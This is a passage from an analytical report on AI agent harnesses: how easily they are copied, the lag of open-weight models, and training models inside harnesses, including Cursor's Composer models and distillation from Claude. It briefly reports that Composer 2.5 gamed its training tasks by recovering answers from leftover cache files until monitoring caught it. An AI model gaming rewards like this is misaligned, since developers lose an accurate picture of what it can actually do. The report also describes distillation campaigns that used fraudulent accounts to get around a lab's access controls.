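The gains almost disappeared when the designers started from a good harness. On GAIA, they achieved 31 percent of the possible improvement when they started from a program that did nothing, but only 2.3 percent, or less than one percentage point, when they started from an agent that already scored 59.6. Automatic design can quickly give a newcomer a competent harness, but these results suggest it is unlikely to help the newcomer overtake a leader whose harness is already good.

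The models that design harnesses are improving, however. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive Claude models and five GPT models released between November 2025 and July 2026, and the gains rose with almost every release in both families. If this continues, competitors will need less and less time to build their own version, and the leader's code will save them less time.

### Rebuilding software with AI

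AI also makes rewriting a program faster. Claw-code's developer rebuilt the core of Claude Code overnight with the leaked source at hand, but a published description can be enough to start from. Google DeepMind described PACEvolve, a successor to AlphaEvolve, without releasing an implementation. One developer then built an open version by directing coding agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

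A competitor with an installed copy of the program can have a coding agent run both the original and its own version, look for differences and correct them. The ProgramBench tests described earlier measure this ability. The best agents scored only a little over 50, but stronger models are now available, so those scores probably understate what a well-funded competitor could do.

Comparing a copied harness with the original is harder than comparing two ordinary programs, because the model may take different steps each time. A rival can avoid this problem by replacing the model with scripted replies, as claw-code's developers did. Any difference in the requests or commands must then come from the harness, but this method finds differences only in situations that someone has scripted.

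### Fixes that a description omits

A benchmark score can hide faults that appear in use. Hugging Face's 24-hour copy answered more than half of the GAIA questions but could not reliably keep a conversation within its model's token limit. Soon after the public demo opened, users reported that it failed after long waits. In two of the errors they posted, the agent had tried to send 419,624 and 709,582 tokens to a model that accepts 128,000. Any developer could add context compression once users had complained, but other faults are much rarer and harder to trace.

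A fault that ruins one run in a thousand has only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in a round of automatic design with 178 runs, two for each of 89 tasks. In a product with a million sessions a day, it would occur about a thousand times a day. The leader's engineers can then find the pattern, fix the fault and leave a comment in the code, as with the limit on failed compressions in Claude Code. A competitor with the source gets the fix immediately, while one without it has to wait for its own users to run into the fault.

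Automatic design is also weak at anticipating the faults its edits introduce. Lin and colleagues found that their editing agent reliably predicted which tasks an edit would fix, but not which it would break. This is the strongest reason to think that benchmark scores understate the value of source code. Nobody has measured how many fixes for such faults a mature harness contains, or how long a competitor would take to rediscover them.

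These fixes also become less valuable as the harness changes. Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code in April 2026 to nearly twice that in July. If a closed harness grew at the same rate, a competitor that obtained the April version would lack nearly half of the July code, although much of the missing code would be for features unrelated to reliability.

### Installed programs and hosted systems

An outsider can learn much less from a hosted agent than from an installed one like Claude Code. If a hosted system coordinates many agents, its owner can hide how it divides the work, which model handles each part, and when it abandons an attempt. Competitors would therefore learn more from a leak of that system's code than from a leak of an installed agent's code.

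The cases from 2024 and 2025 only loosely support the idea that hosting a harness makes it harder to copy. Devin and Deep Research were hosted, and their open counterparts scored lower, but they also used different models. AlphaEvolve also ran on its developer's own servers, yet OpenEvolve came within 0.001 of its circle-packing result, helped by a detailed paper. A good public description can make up for much of what rivals can't see in a hosted system.

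Some installed harnesses now get part of their design from a server. Codex, for example, downloads prompts and tool settings for each OpenAI model, so OpenAI can adjust the harness on the day it releases a new model without users installing an update. A competitor can read the new settings once they reach a user's machine, but OpenAI can develop and test them with the model before anyone else has access to it.

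## Have open-source agent frameworks narrowed the gap with the leading labs?

Competitors often don't need to build a harness, because several good ones are free to download. These have given start-ups, researchers and users of open-weight models a competent agent, but they have not closed the gap with the leading labs. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. A lack of good harnesses therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, though nobody can tell from the record how large the gap would be if every harness had stayed closed.

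### The main open harnesses

| Harness | Developer | First appeared | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (first called OpenDevin) | Independent developers | March 2024 | MIT (core) |
| SWE-agent | Princeton | April 2024 | MIT |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | March 2025 | MIT |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Princeton and Stanford | July 2025 | MIT |
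| Qwen Code | Alibaba | July 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | August 2026 | MIT |

The dates for OpenHands, OpenCode and Codex CLI mark the first recorded change to each project's code. They come from *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026), which surveyed 246 open-source projects.

SWE-agent came with commands designed for a language model, such as a file viewer that shows a limited number of lines at a time. Mini-SWE-agent, released 15 months later, omits them because models had become much better at using an ordinary command line.

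Until spring 2025, the main open harnesses came from universities and independent developers. The open-source release of Codex CLI then let competitors read and reuse a leading lab's harness, and Gemini CLI followed two months later. By the time Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, the code for two of its main rivals had been public for at least nine months.

Both licences allow a company to build the code into a closed commercial product if it keeps the copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also requires the company to mark the files it changes, and grants it a licence to any patents the contributors hold on their code. A company that reuses Codex or Gemini CLI therefore takes on much less legal risk than one that copies the leaked Claude Code files.

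DeepSeek Harness is the newest of the eight. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) describes it as a developer preview with a small core, separate plugins for the other functions and a permanent log of everything the agent does. A start-up could replace one plugin and keep the rest. InfoQ cautions that adoption may depend on how stable the plugins are and how well DeepSeek maintains the interfaces that connect them.

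A competitor that builds on an open-source harness can also adopt later fixes as they appear, whereas a leak provides only a single version. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that about 30 percent of the code changes fixed bugs. Competitors get these updates only while the owner keeps publishing them, and Google has since moved from Gemini CLI to a closed successor.

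### How Alibaba reused Gemini CLI

Qwen Code is the clearest case of one AI developer building on another's published harness. Alibaba released it with a new model, Qwen3-Coder, in July 2025, about four weeks after Google published Gemini CLI. The launch post described Qwen Code as "Forked from Gemini Code". Willison noted at the time that this meant Gemini CLI and that the licence allowed the fork.

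Alibaba has described its changes only briefly. Qwen, its model team, said in the original introduction that it adapted the program from Gemini CLI and improved the parser and tool support for Qwen3-Coder. The parser finds tool calls in the model's output, so it has to match the format the model learned in training. *不只是写代码*, an Alibaba Cloud guide for developers, gives the same account. It also reproduces the prompt from an early version, which identifies the model as Qwen Code, an agent developed by Alibaba.

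Qwen then developed the harness and the model together. In a January 2026 announcement, Qwen (2026) wrote that it had trained the model to understand tools and adapted the framework to the model. By then Qwen Code had skills, subagents and a planning mode, and it could connect to models through the formats that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use. The announcement doesn't mention Gemini CLI.

No published test shows how much the fork improved Alibaba's results. Morph's *Qwen Code CLI* (2026), a vendor's comparison, puts Qwen3-Coder at 69.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Code at 80.8 percent. Those scores come from different models, so the 11-point difference can't be credited to the harness. A fair test would run Qwen3-Coder in both Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, changing Gemini CLI only as needed to connect the model.

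Later results suggest that Qwen Code is competent but unremarkable. In the earlier *Polar* experiments, a small Qwen model did about as well in the open-source Pi as in Alibaba's own Qwen Code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no upward trend in the resolve rate over 35 releases of Qwen Code. Releases with more new features tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.44), but they also used more tokens.

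Alibaba probably benefited mainly by saving time, since it had a working harness ready the day its model came out. The saving was limited, because Codex CLI had been available under the same licence since April and OpenHands for more than a year. Building the model required far more than a few weeks of changes to an existing program. Alibaba used 20,000 practice environments running in parallel on its cloud, according to the launch post that Willison quotes.

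### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a public closed model first matched or beat the current best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

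The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Moonshot had offered the model through its own paid service since 23 October, and counting from that date would make the lag at launch 52 days.

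This measure is backward-looking, so it doesn't show how long the open-weight model will take to reach today's best score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best score among public closed models had risen from about 323 to 368 in the previous 177 days, or nearly 8 points a month. At that pace, 31 points amount to about four months of progress. Both figures exclude the labs' unreleased models, which may have reached these scores earlier.

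Raschka took the scores from the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, as Bulut's leaderboard analysis does. A 2024 model and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, because the older one fails almost every test that challenges the newer one. But they can still be compared through models from 2025 if each shares some tests with those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar way of combining benchmarks into a single scale.

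The research organisation Epoch AI has its own index of this kind, with a version for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry used it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). That put it six to seven months behind in October, when the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

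Britain's AI Security Institute measured a shorter lag on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. That is the lag at launch, while Epoch's figure also includes the time since GLM-5.3 came out. The two organisations also used different tests, so their results don't show that the lag grew.

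Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public data and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model, intentionally or not, on tasks that resemble a public test. The longer lag may be the better guide for a competitor's customers, because their work is not in any benchmark.

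### Which harness the tests used

A three-month lag could reflect better models, better harnesses or both, so it matters which harness each test used. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness on any given test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models attempt two sets of command-line tasks in mini-SWE-agent, without context compression, and programming and office projects in Stirrup, the company's own open-source harness.

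Those four tests make up 55 percent of the Intelligence Index, a separate score that the company uses to compare new models. In most of the rest, models answer questions without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index, which Raschka used, as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. Its comparisons between agents should therefore mostly use shared harnesses too.

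When both models run in the same harness, Claude gets no help from Claude Code and Kimi isn't held back by Moonshot's less mature harness. The 93-day lag is therefore mainly a lag between models, and it corresponds to the part of the gap that would remain if every competitor had the same software. This is the best evidence in the record that publishing a harness can't close the gap by itself.

The same design makes the Progress Index a poor measure of whether open harnesses have helped. If the spread of OpenCode had made every start-up's product much better, the index would not have changed, because it doesn't measure those products. It also leaves out any advantage Anthropic gets from running Claude in Claude Code. The gap between finished products could be larger or smaller than 93 days.

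Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure is harder to interpret because Mantell and Stewart don't name the harnesses behind it. For an older command-line benchmark, Epoch AI lists scores for pairs of models and harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Goose. If a closed model was tested on cybersecurity in its native harness and GLM-5.3 in a basic one, part of the six-to-seven-month gap would be due to the harness.

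Measuring the gap between finished products would require testing complete agents over several years. Artificial Analysis now ranks coding agents as combinations of a model and a harness, but the harness comparison section of its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page still read "Coming soon" in November 2026.

### Has the lag shrunk as harnesses spread?

If open harnesses were closing the gap, products built with them should have gained on the leaders since 2024. No long series of product scores exists to test this, so the next-best evidence is the lag between models. That lag shows no steady decline in Raschka's figures, which date each model from the day its weights became public.

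| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

When Meta released Llama 3.1, SWE-agent and OpenHands were only months old and no leading lab had published a harness. More than two years later, the best open-weight model's lag behind the leading labs at launch was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's. But this comparison uses five selected models, which are too few to establish a trend.

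Amazon and Moonshot could both use all the harnesses in the first table, yet their models were about three months apart in December 2026. Free access to harnesses can't explain that difference.

Other measures show conflicting trends. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, puts the lag at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months for recent models in mid-2026. AISI put the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later at 4 to 7 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag on its general index rose slightly, from three months and about 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026.

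A June 2026 forecast shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

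The gap in points can also change within weeks. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models had come out since October, and a change in the index's tests may explain some of the difference.

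### Three changes at once

Even a clear decline in the lag would not prove that open harnesses caused it. Developers of open-weight models also improved their training methods over the same period, and some may have trained on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation. Alibaba released its harness, Qwen Code, together with its model Qwen3-Coder, so it is hard to separate their effects even within one company.

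The role of distillation is disputed. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that doubts about Chinese models grew in autumn 2026. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a model that attracted much attention. Some observers concluded that open-weight models had been advancing mainly by copying closed ones.

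She Zongming disagrees and points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved on its predecessor after the defences were in place. Moonshot had earlier attributed Kimi K3's gains to its own design changes, including a new optimiser (which adjusts the model's weights during training) and a new form of attention (which relates different parts of a text). These changes could not have come from copying another model's answers. But Moonshot could have used distillation as well, and K3.1 Pro, released in October, may have learned from outputs collected before the defences took effect. Its release therefore weakens the claim that open-weight models depend entirely on distillation, but how much distillation contributed remains unknown.

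Open harnesses may also have helped because developers can use them to train their models. Part of a rise in an open-weight model's score could then come from the harness used in training, even if the test ran every model in the same harness.

Researchers could isolate the direct effect of harnesses by testing an open-weight model and a closed model from 2024 in both that year's SWE-agent and a current harness. If the open-weight model gained more from the newer software, better harnesses would have narrowed the gap between the two. Hu and colleagues did part of this when they ran several generations of Qwen and DeepSeek models in two harnesses, but they didn't include a leading lab's model, so their results can't show how the gap changed.

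The experiments with fixed models give a rough idea of how much time a better harness could save. Switching from one competent harness to another typically added 1 to 5 points on code repair. When SWE-bench Verified scores were rising by more than three points a month, 5 points was about six weeks of progress. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the benchmarks differ and that pace no longer applies, but six weeks is shorter than the lag on almost every measure above.

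### Who gains most

A start-up without a harness gains the most from an open one. It can sell an agent without writing a control loop or a permission system, and can choose the model separately. Many developers have done this. Zaninotto's survey includes dozens of projects with tens of thousands of GitHub stars each, and OpenCode alone had 208,000 by September 2026. Stars measure interest better than use, but a harness that works with many companies' models clearly appeals to developers.

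Researchers benefit from open-source harnesses because they can hold the harness fixed or change one part of it. Artificial Analysis now uses Mini-SWE-agent for measurement, as do many of the experiments described earlier. Ben Sghaier and colleagues could test 35 releases of Qwen Code because Alibaba had published each one and the program works with a model running on a researcher's own computers.

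With an open harness, people who use open-weight models can run a complete agent without an account at any AI lab. Qwen advertises both the framework and the Qwen3-Coder model as open source in its 2026 introduction to Qwen Code. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation work, while closed labs may pull ahead in areas where they can train on user feedback.

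The combination still has limits on office tasks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, and open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, according to Mantell and Stewart. Attackers can also use open-weight models. In a test described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

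Rival frontier labs gain the least, because they already have harness teams. Google has had its own harness since June 2025 and could read Codex CLI's code throughout that time, yet it spent much of 2026 further behind the leaders than it had been in February. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on Epoch AI's general index in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, 3 points behind the two leading models. Part of that increase is because Flash is a small, fast model and Argon is a flagship. But Google nearly caught up on this index by releasing a stronger model, which it could not have got from a competitor's harness code.

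## Can harness code help a competitor train a better model?

A competitor can use a harness to train its model as well as to run it, and this training often improves the model's performance more than switching harnesses does. The competitor rarely needs the leader's source code to do this, because it can train its model in an open harness or in the leader's ordinary closed-source program.

The comparisons in earlier sections mostly kept each model fixed, so they miss this effect. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, split an agent's score into two parts:

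score = ceiling of the harness − mismatch

The ceiling is the best score the harness allows, and the mismatch is what the model loses through poor decisions in that harness. Suppose a model scores 70 in harness X, which has a ceiling of 80, and 65 in harness Y, which has a ceiling of 90. A test with a fixed model favours X. But if training in Y cuts the mismatch from 25 points to 10, the score there rises to 80, which is X's ceiling. In the experiments by Mu and colleagues, some new harnesses had a higher ceiling but did worse in the fixed-model comparison. After further training, they all beat the original agent.

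### How a model learns inside a harness

The developer first collects tasks that software can grade, such as bug fixes that come with tests, like those in SWE-bench. The model then attempts each task in the harness. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The tests determine whether the attempt succeeded.

There are two main ways to learn from these attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the successful trajectories and trains a model to imitate them. They can come from a different, stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own successes and failures. It typically attempts each task several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the others:

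advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The software adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The updated model then runs in the harness for the next round. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

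| Step | What the developer needs | Does the harness code supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect tasks | Projects, problem descriptions and tests | No |
| Run the model | A model, a harness and isolated computers | Only the harness |
| Grade the attempts | Reliable tests and protection against cheating | No |
| Update the weights | Training software and chips | No |

Good training tasks are hard to find. For *LEGO-RL*, researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong started with 36,884 candidates and removed those that were unsuitable or that they could not run and grade reliably. They had a model attempt each remaining task four times and kept the 2,699 that it solved one to three times, about 7 percent of the original pool. To test the screening, they also trained a model on 951 unfiltered tasks, which produced no net improvement. In the screening attempts, the model had never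 solved 73 percent of those tasks and had solved 13 percent every time.

The researchers also had to stop the model from earning rewards without doing the work. They restricted its network access and hid the project's history, where it might have found the answer.

Running the attempts takes a lot of computing power. One training run involves eight attempts at each of 2,699 tasks, repeated three times, or about 65,000 attempts. In OpenHands, an attempt took 15 minutes on average, so 65,000 attempts take more than 16,000 hours, though many ran in parallel.

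### Training inside a closed program

*LEGO-RL* shows that a developer doesn't need a harness's source code to train a model in it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B separately in OpenHands, OpenCode and an unmodified copy of Claude Code. They wrote a small adapter to start each harness, and a program between the harness and the model recorded every token the model produced. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model resolved in the harness it was trained in.

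| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0 | 70.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 |

A developer using OpenCode would have gained 6.8 points by switching to OpenHands, or 9.4 by keeping OpenCode and training the model. The trained model also did some of the checking that a harness might otherwise enforce. In OpenHands, the model reread a file after editing it in 74 percent of attempts before training and 98 percent after.

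This method has limits. When a harness compressed or rewrote the conversation, the researchers excluded the affected text from training because they could no longer match it reliably to the model's output. They also kept subagents' work out of the main agent's training record. A developer that controls the harness can train a model to write better summaries or to work as a subagent, so source code is more useful here than a closed program. But any open harness with those features offers the same advantage.

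### Learning from recorded runs

Researchers have used open harnesses to produce training data since at least 2024. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) reports that SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, two collections of programming tasks for training agents, build on OpenHands, and that SWE-smith builds on SWE-agent. The paper's own project ran Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands to build its training material, then trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

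The stronger model can also be open. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) had the open-weight Kimi-K2 attempt the SWE-Gym tasks twice in OpenHands, then trained a model on the successful trajectories to teach it to use the tools. A competitor could reproduce this step without a leading lab's code or models.

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that models improved more on SWE-bench when they trained on harder tasks and longer trajectories. Removing the file-editing steps from some of the training data greatly reduced the improvement. A trajectory's difficulty, its length and whether it includes file edits depend mostly on the choice of task and the model that attempts it, since almost every coding harness can edit files.

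Developers can also combine training data from several harnesses. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the training data for two coding models included 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and similar harnesses. The developers kept each harness's own way of using subagents, compression and reminders, and report that this variety helped the models generalise in internal tests. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in the harness they planned to ship, running several thousand isolated environments at once.

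### Does the training carry over to other harnesses?

A model that improves only in the harness it trained in is less useful to customers who prefer another. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) separated two skills a model can learn from a trajectory, solving the task and operating the harness. They trained a small Qwen model on successful solutions from other harnesses, along with examples in the target harness whose instructions spelled out every step, so the model only had to carry them out.

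On a test of multi-turn tool use, the model scored 8.5 percent after training on the solutions, 32.5 percent after practising with the harness, and 58.8 percent after both. Trajectories from a leader's agent may therefore be of little help to a competitor until its own model has also practised in the harness where it will work. The competitor can run that practice itself, since the tasks come with their answers.

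Lee and colleagues found that training a model to imitate runs from a single harness sometimes reduced its success in another harness to almost zero, while reinforcement learning in a single harness caused no such collapse. The effect of imitation also depends on what the model learns from the runs. *DCAS* reports that planning habits learned from one harness's runs carried over to newer versions of that harness and to other harnesses the model had never used.

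In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such specialisation by varying the harness during training. They made three versions of each of five components: the instructions, the tools, the format of the results, context management and the order of work. From the 243 possible combinations, they chose 18 in which every pair of versions from different components appeared equally often, and trained models on 13,500 office and programming tasks. The table shows the average success rate on three benchmarks in Claude Code, which they had not used for training.

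| Model | Before training | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

With a second reinforcement-learning method, training in the 18 variants beat training in the single harness by 2.5 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger. Bai and colleagues also report that training in their variants worked better than training in OpenClaw alone, although OpenClaw is a complete product. A competitor that wants its model to work well in Claude Code may therefore get better results by training it in many variants of the competitor's own simple harness than in a single elaborate one.

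Training in several harnesses doesn't always help. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on trajectories from four harnesses, and its score in those harnesses rose by less than one point. The gain was close to zero in a fifth harness not used for training. The choice of harness made a much larger difference, with 7.1 points between the best and the worst.

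The number of useful tasks may explain part of the contrast. Le and colleagues had 183 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, and their model solved only about 6 percent of the benchmark. They also trained on stored trajectories, while Bai and colleagues used new attempts by the model as it improved. Stale data can't fully explain the contrast, though, because replacing the trajectories halfway through training brought no clear improvement.

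### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor is the best example of a harness company that trained its own model. Its code editor became popular while running other companies' models, and in October 2025 it released its first Composer model. Willison quoted Cursor as saying that teaching the model to use the harness's tools required hundreds of thousands of coding environments running at once. Cursor would not say at the time which model it had started from.

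Cursor disclosed more about the next version, Composer 2. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in the harness its customers use. It also ran a second copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave as they do in the product.

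Cursor controlled its harness, so it could change the harness for training. It removed some tools and made others stricter about the calls they accepted. When the model had to summarise its own work during a long attempt, the final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned which details to keep. Cursor reports that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate compression prompt.

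The table gives success rates in percent. All the results come from Cursor's harness except Claude's on Terminal-Bench, which comes from Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Training closed 91 percent of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, and about three-quarters of the gap on the two public benchmarks, without any change to the harness. Few of the harness changes in earlier sections had nearly as large an effect.

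These figures probably overstate the improvement. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, the kind of work the company trained the model to do. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5, only 0.7 points below Composer 2, so much of the 8.6-point gain there may come from learning to use Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 was still 13 points behind the leader's best result, the 75.1 percent that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4.

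Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and reached 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The model started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, and Cursor's own training used 85 percent of the computing budget.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to harder tasks and new training methods. The company used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, the model has to rebuild it, and the project's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring software to catch them.

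Cursor had a successful harness but still wanted more computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 for a reported $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). In its announcement, Cursor said a main benefit was access to SpaceX's chips, which would let it build stronger models (Cursor, 2026).

SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together before SpaceX finished buying Cursor. They used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. A company that copies a harness doesn't get such records, because they come from the people who use the product. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX also kept Cursor's harness when the product became Grok Build in November 2026.

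### Distillation from Claude

A competitor can also learn from a leader's model by collecting its outputs, which requires access to the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

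| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordinating tools |

About 99 percent of the exchanges came from the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, which both targeted agent skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had much less reason to switch so quickly if the harness were the main source of Claude's strength as an agent.

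An attempt in the OpenHands run for *LEGO-RL* took about 47 rounds at the start of training. If each exchange were one round of a similar task, 13 million exchanges would make about 280,000 attempts, roughly four times as many as in that run. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, and many may have been single questions.

In addition to trajectories, a competitor could use a leading model to supply tasks and graders, two of the things that harness code lacks. Anthropic says that competitors may use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria.

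How much the three developers gained is less clear. Anthropic links the campaigns to them using technical evidence such as request metadata and IP addresses, but it gives no before-and-after scores for their models. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Anthropic doesn't say whether Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model that Composer 2 is built on, was trained on Claude's outputs.

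*The Real Cost of AI Engineering* describes anti-distillation code in the leaked Claude Code source. This fits Anthropic's statement, five weeks before the leak, that it was developing safeguards in its products as well as in its models and the service that runs them, and it confirmed that at least some of the protection was in the harness itself. No public test seems to show how well the code worked.

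Most of the defences Anthropic describes operate outside the harness. The company uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns in requests to its servers, searches for accounts that act together, verifies some types of customers more strictly and shares technical signs of distillation with other labs. The leaked source does not show how these systems make their decisions, and Anthropic can change the systems without updating Claude Code.

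### Which ingredient is scarce

Harness code is easier to get than anything else a competitor needs to train a better model. Several good harnesses are free, competitors can train with closed ones without seeing the source code, and training on a set of simple variants can work better than training on one complete product.

Trajectories are harder to judge because their value depends on the model that produced them. A competitor can generate as many as it likes with an open-weight model, but those trajectories only demonstrate what that model can do. Successful trajectories from a stronger model can help the competitor's model learn tasks it always fails on its own, where reinforcement learning gets no signal because no attempt succeeds. Access to the leading model is therefore scarcer than the code or ordinary trajectories. A lab can limit that access by closing accounts, but it can't recall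 leaked code.

A developer with good tasks can still improve a model without access to the leader. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks, using only reinforcement learning. The model improved on all six benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not used in training, including Claude Code. The 20-point gain came from the Claude Code test, but it is less certain than it looks because it amounts to only four more tasks solved out of 20.

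Tasks are becoming easier to obtain too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six models whose developers released the weights, the pre-training data, the training code and the software that creates the tasks. The developers found that their largest model struggled with unfamiliar harness formats, so they used a final round of supervised fine-tuning to address this and other gaps.

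Training that model on agent tasks and other specialised skills took 13.3 days. Most of the computing power went into pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens of text, before the model learned to work in any harness. A competitor can skip pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, as Cursor did, but it then depends on another developer to publish a strong one.

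## Why do some labs publish their harnesses while others keep them closed?

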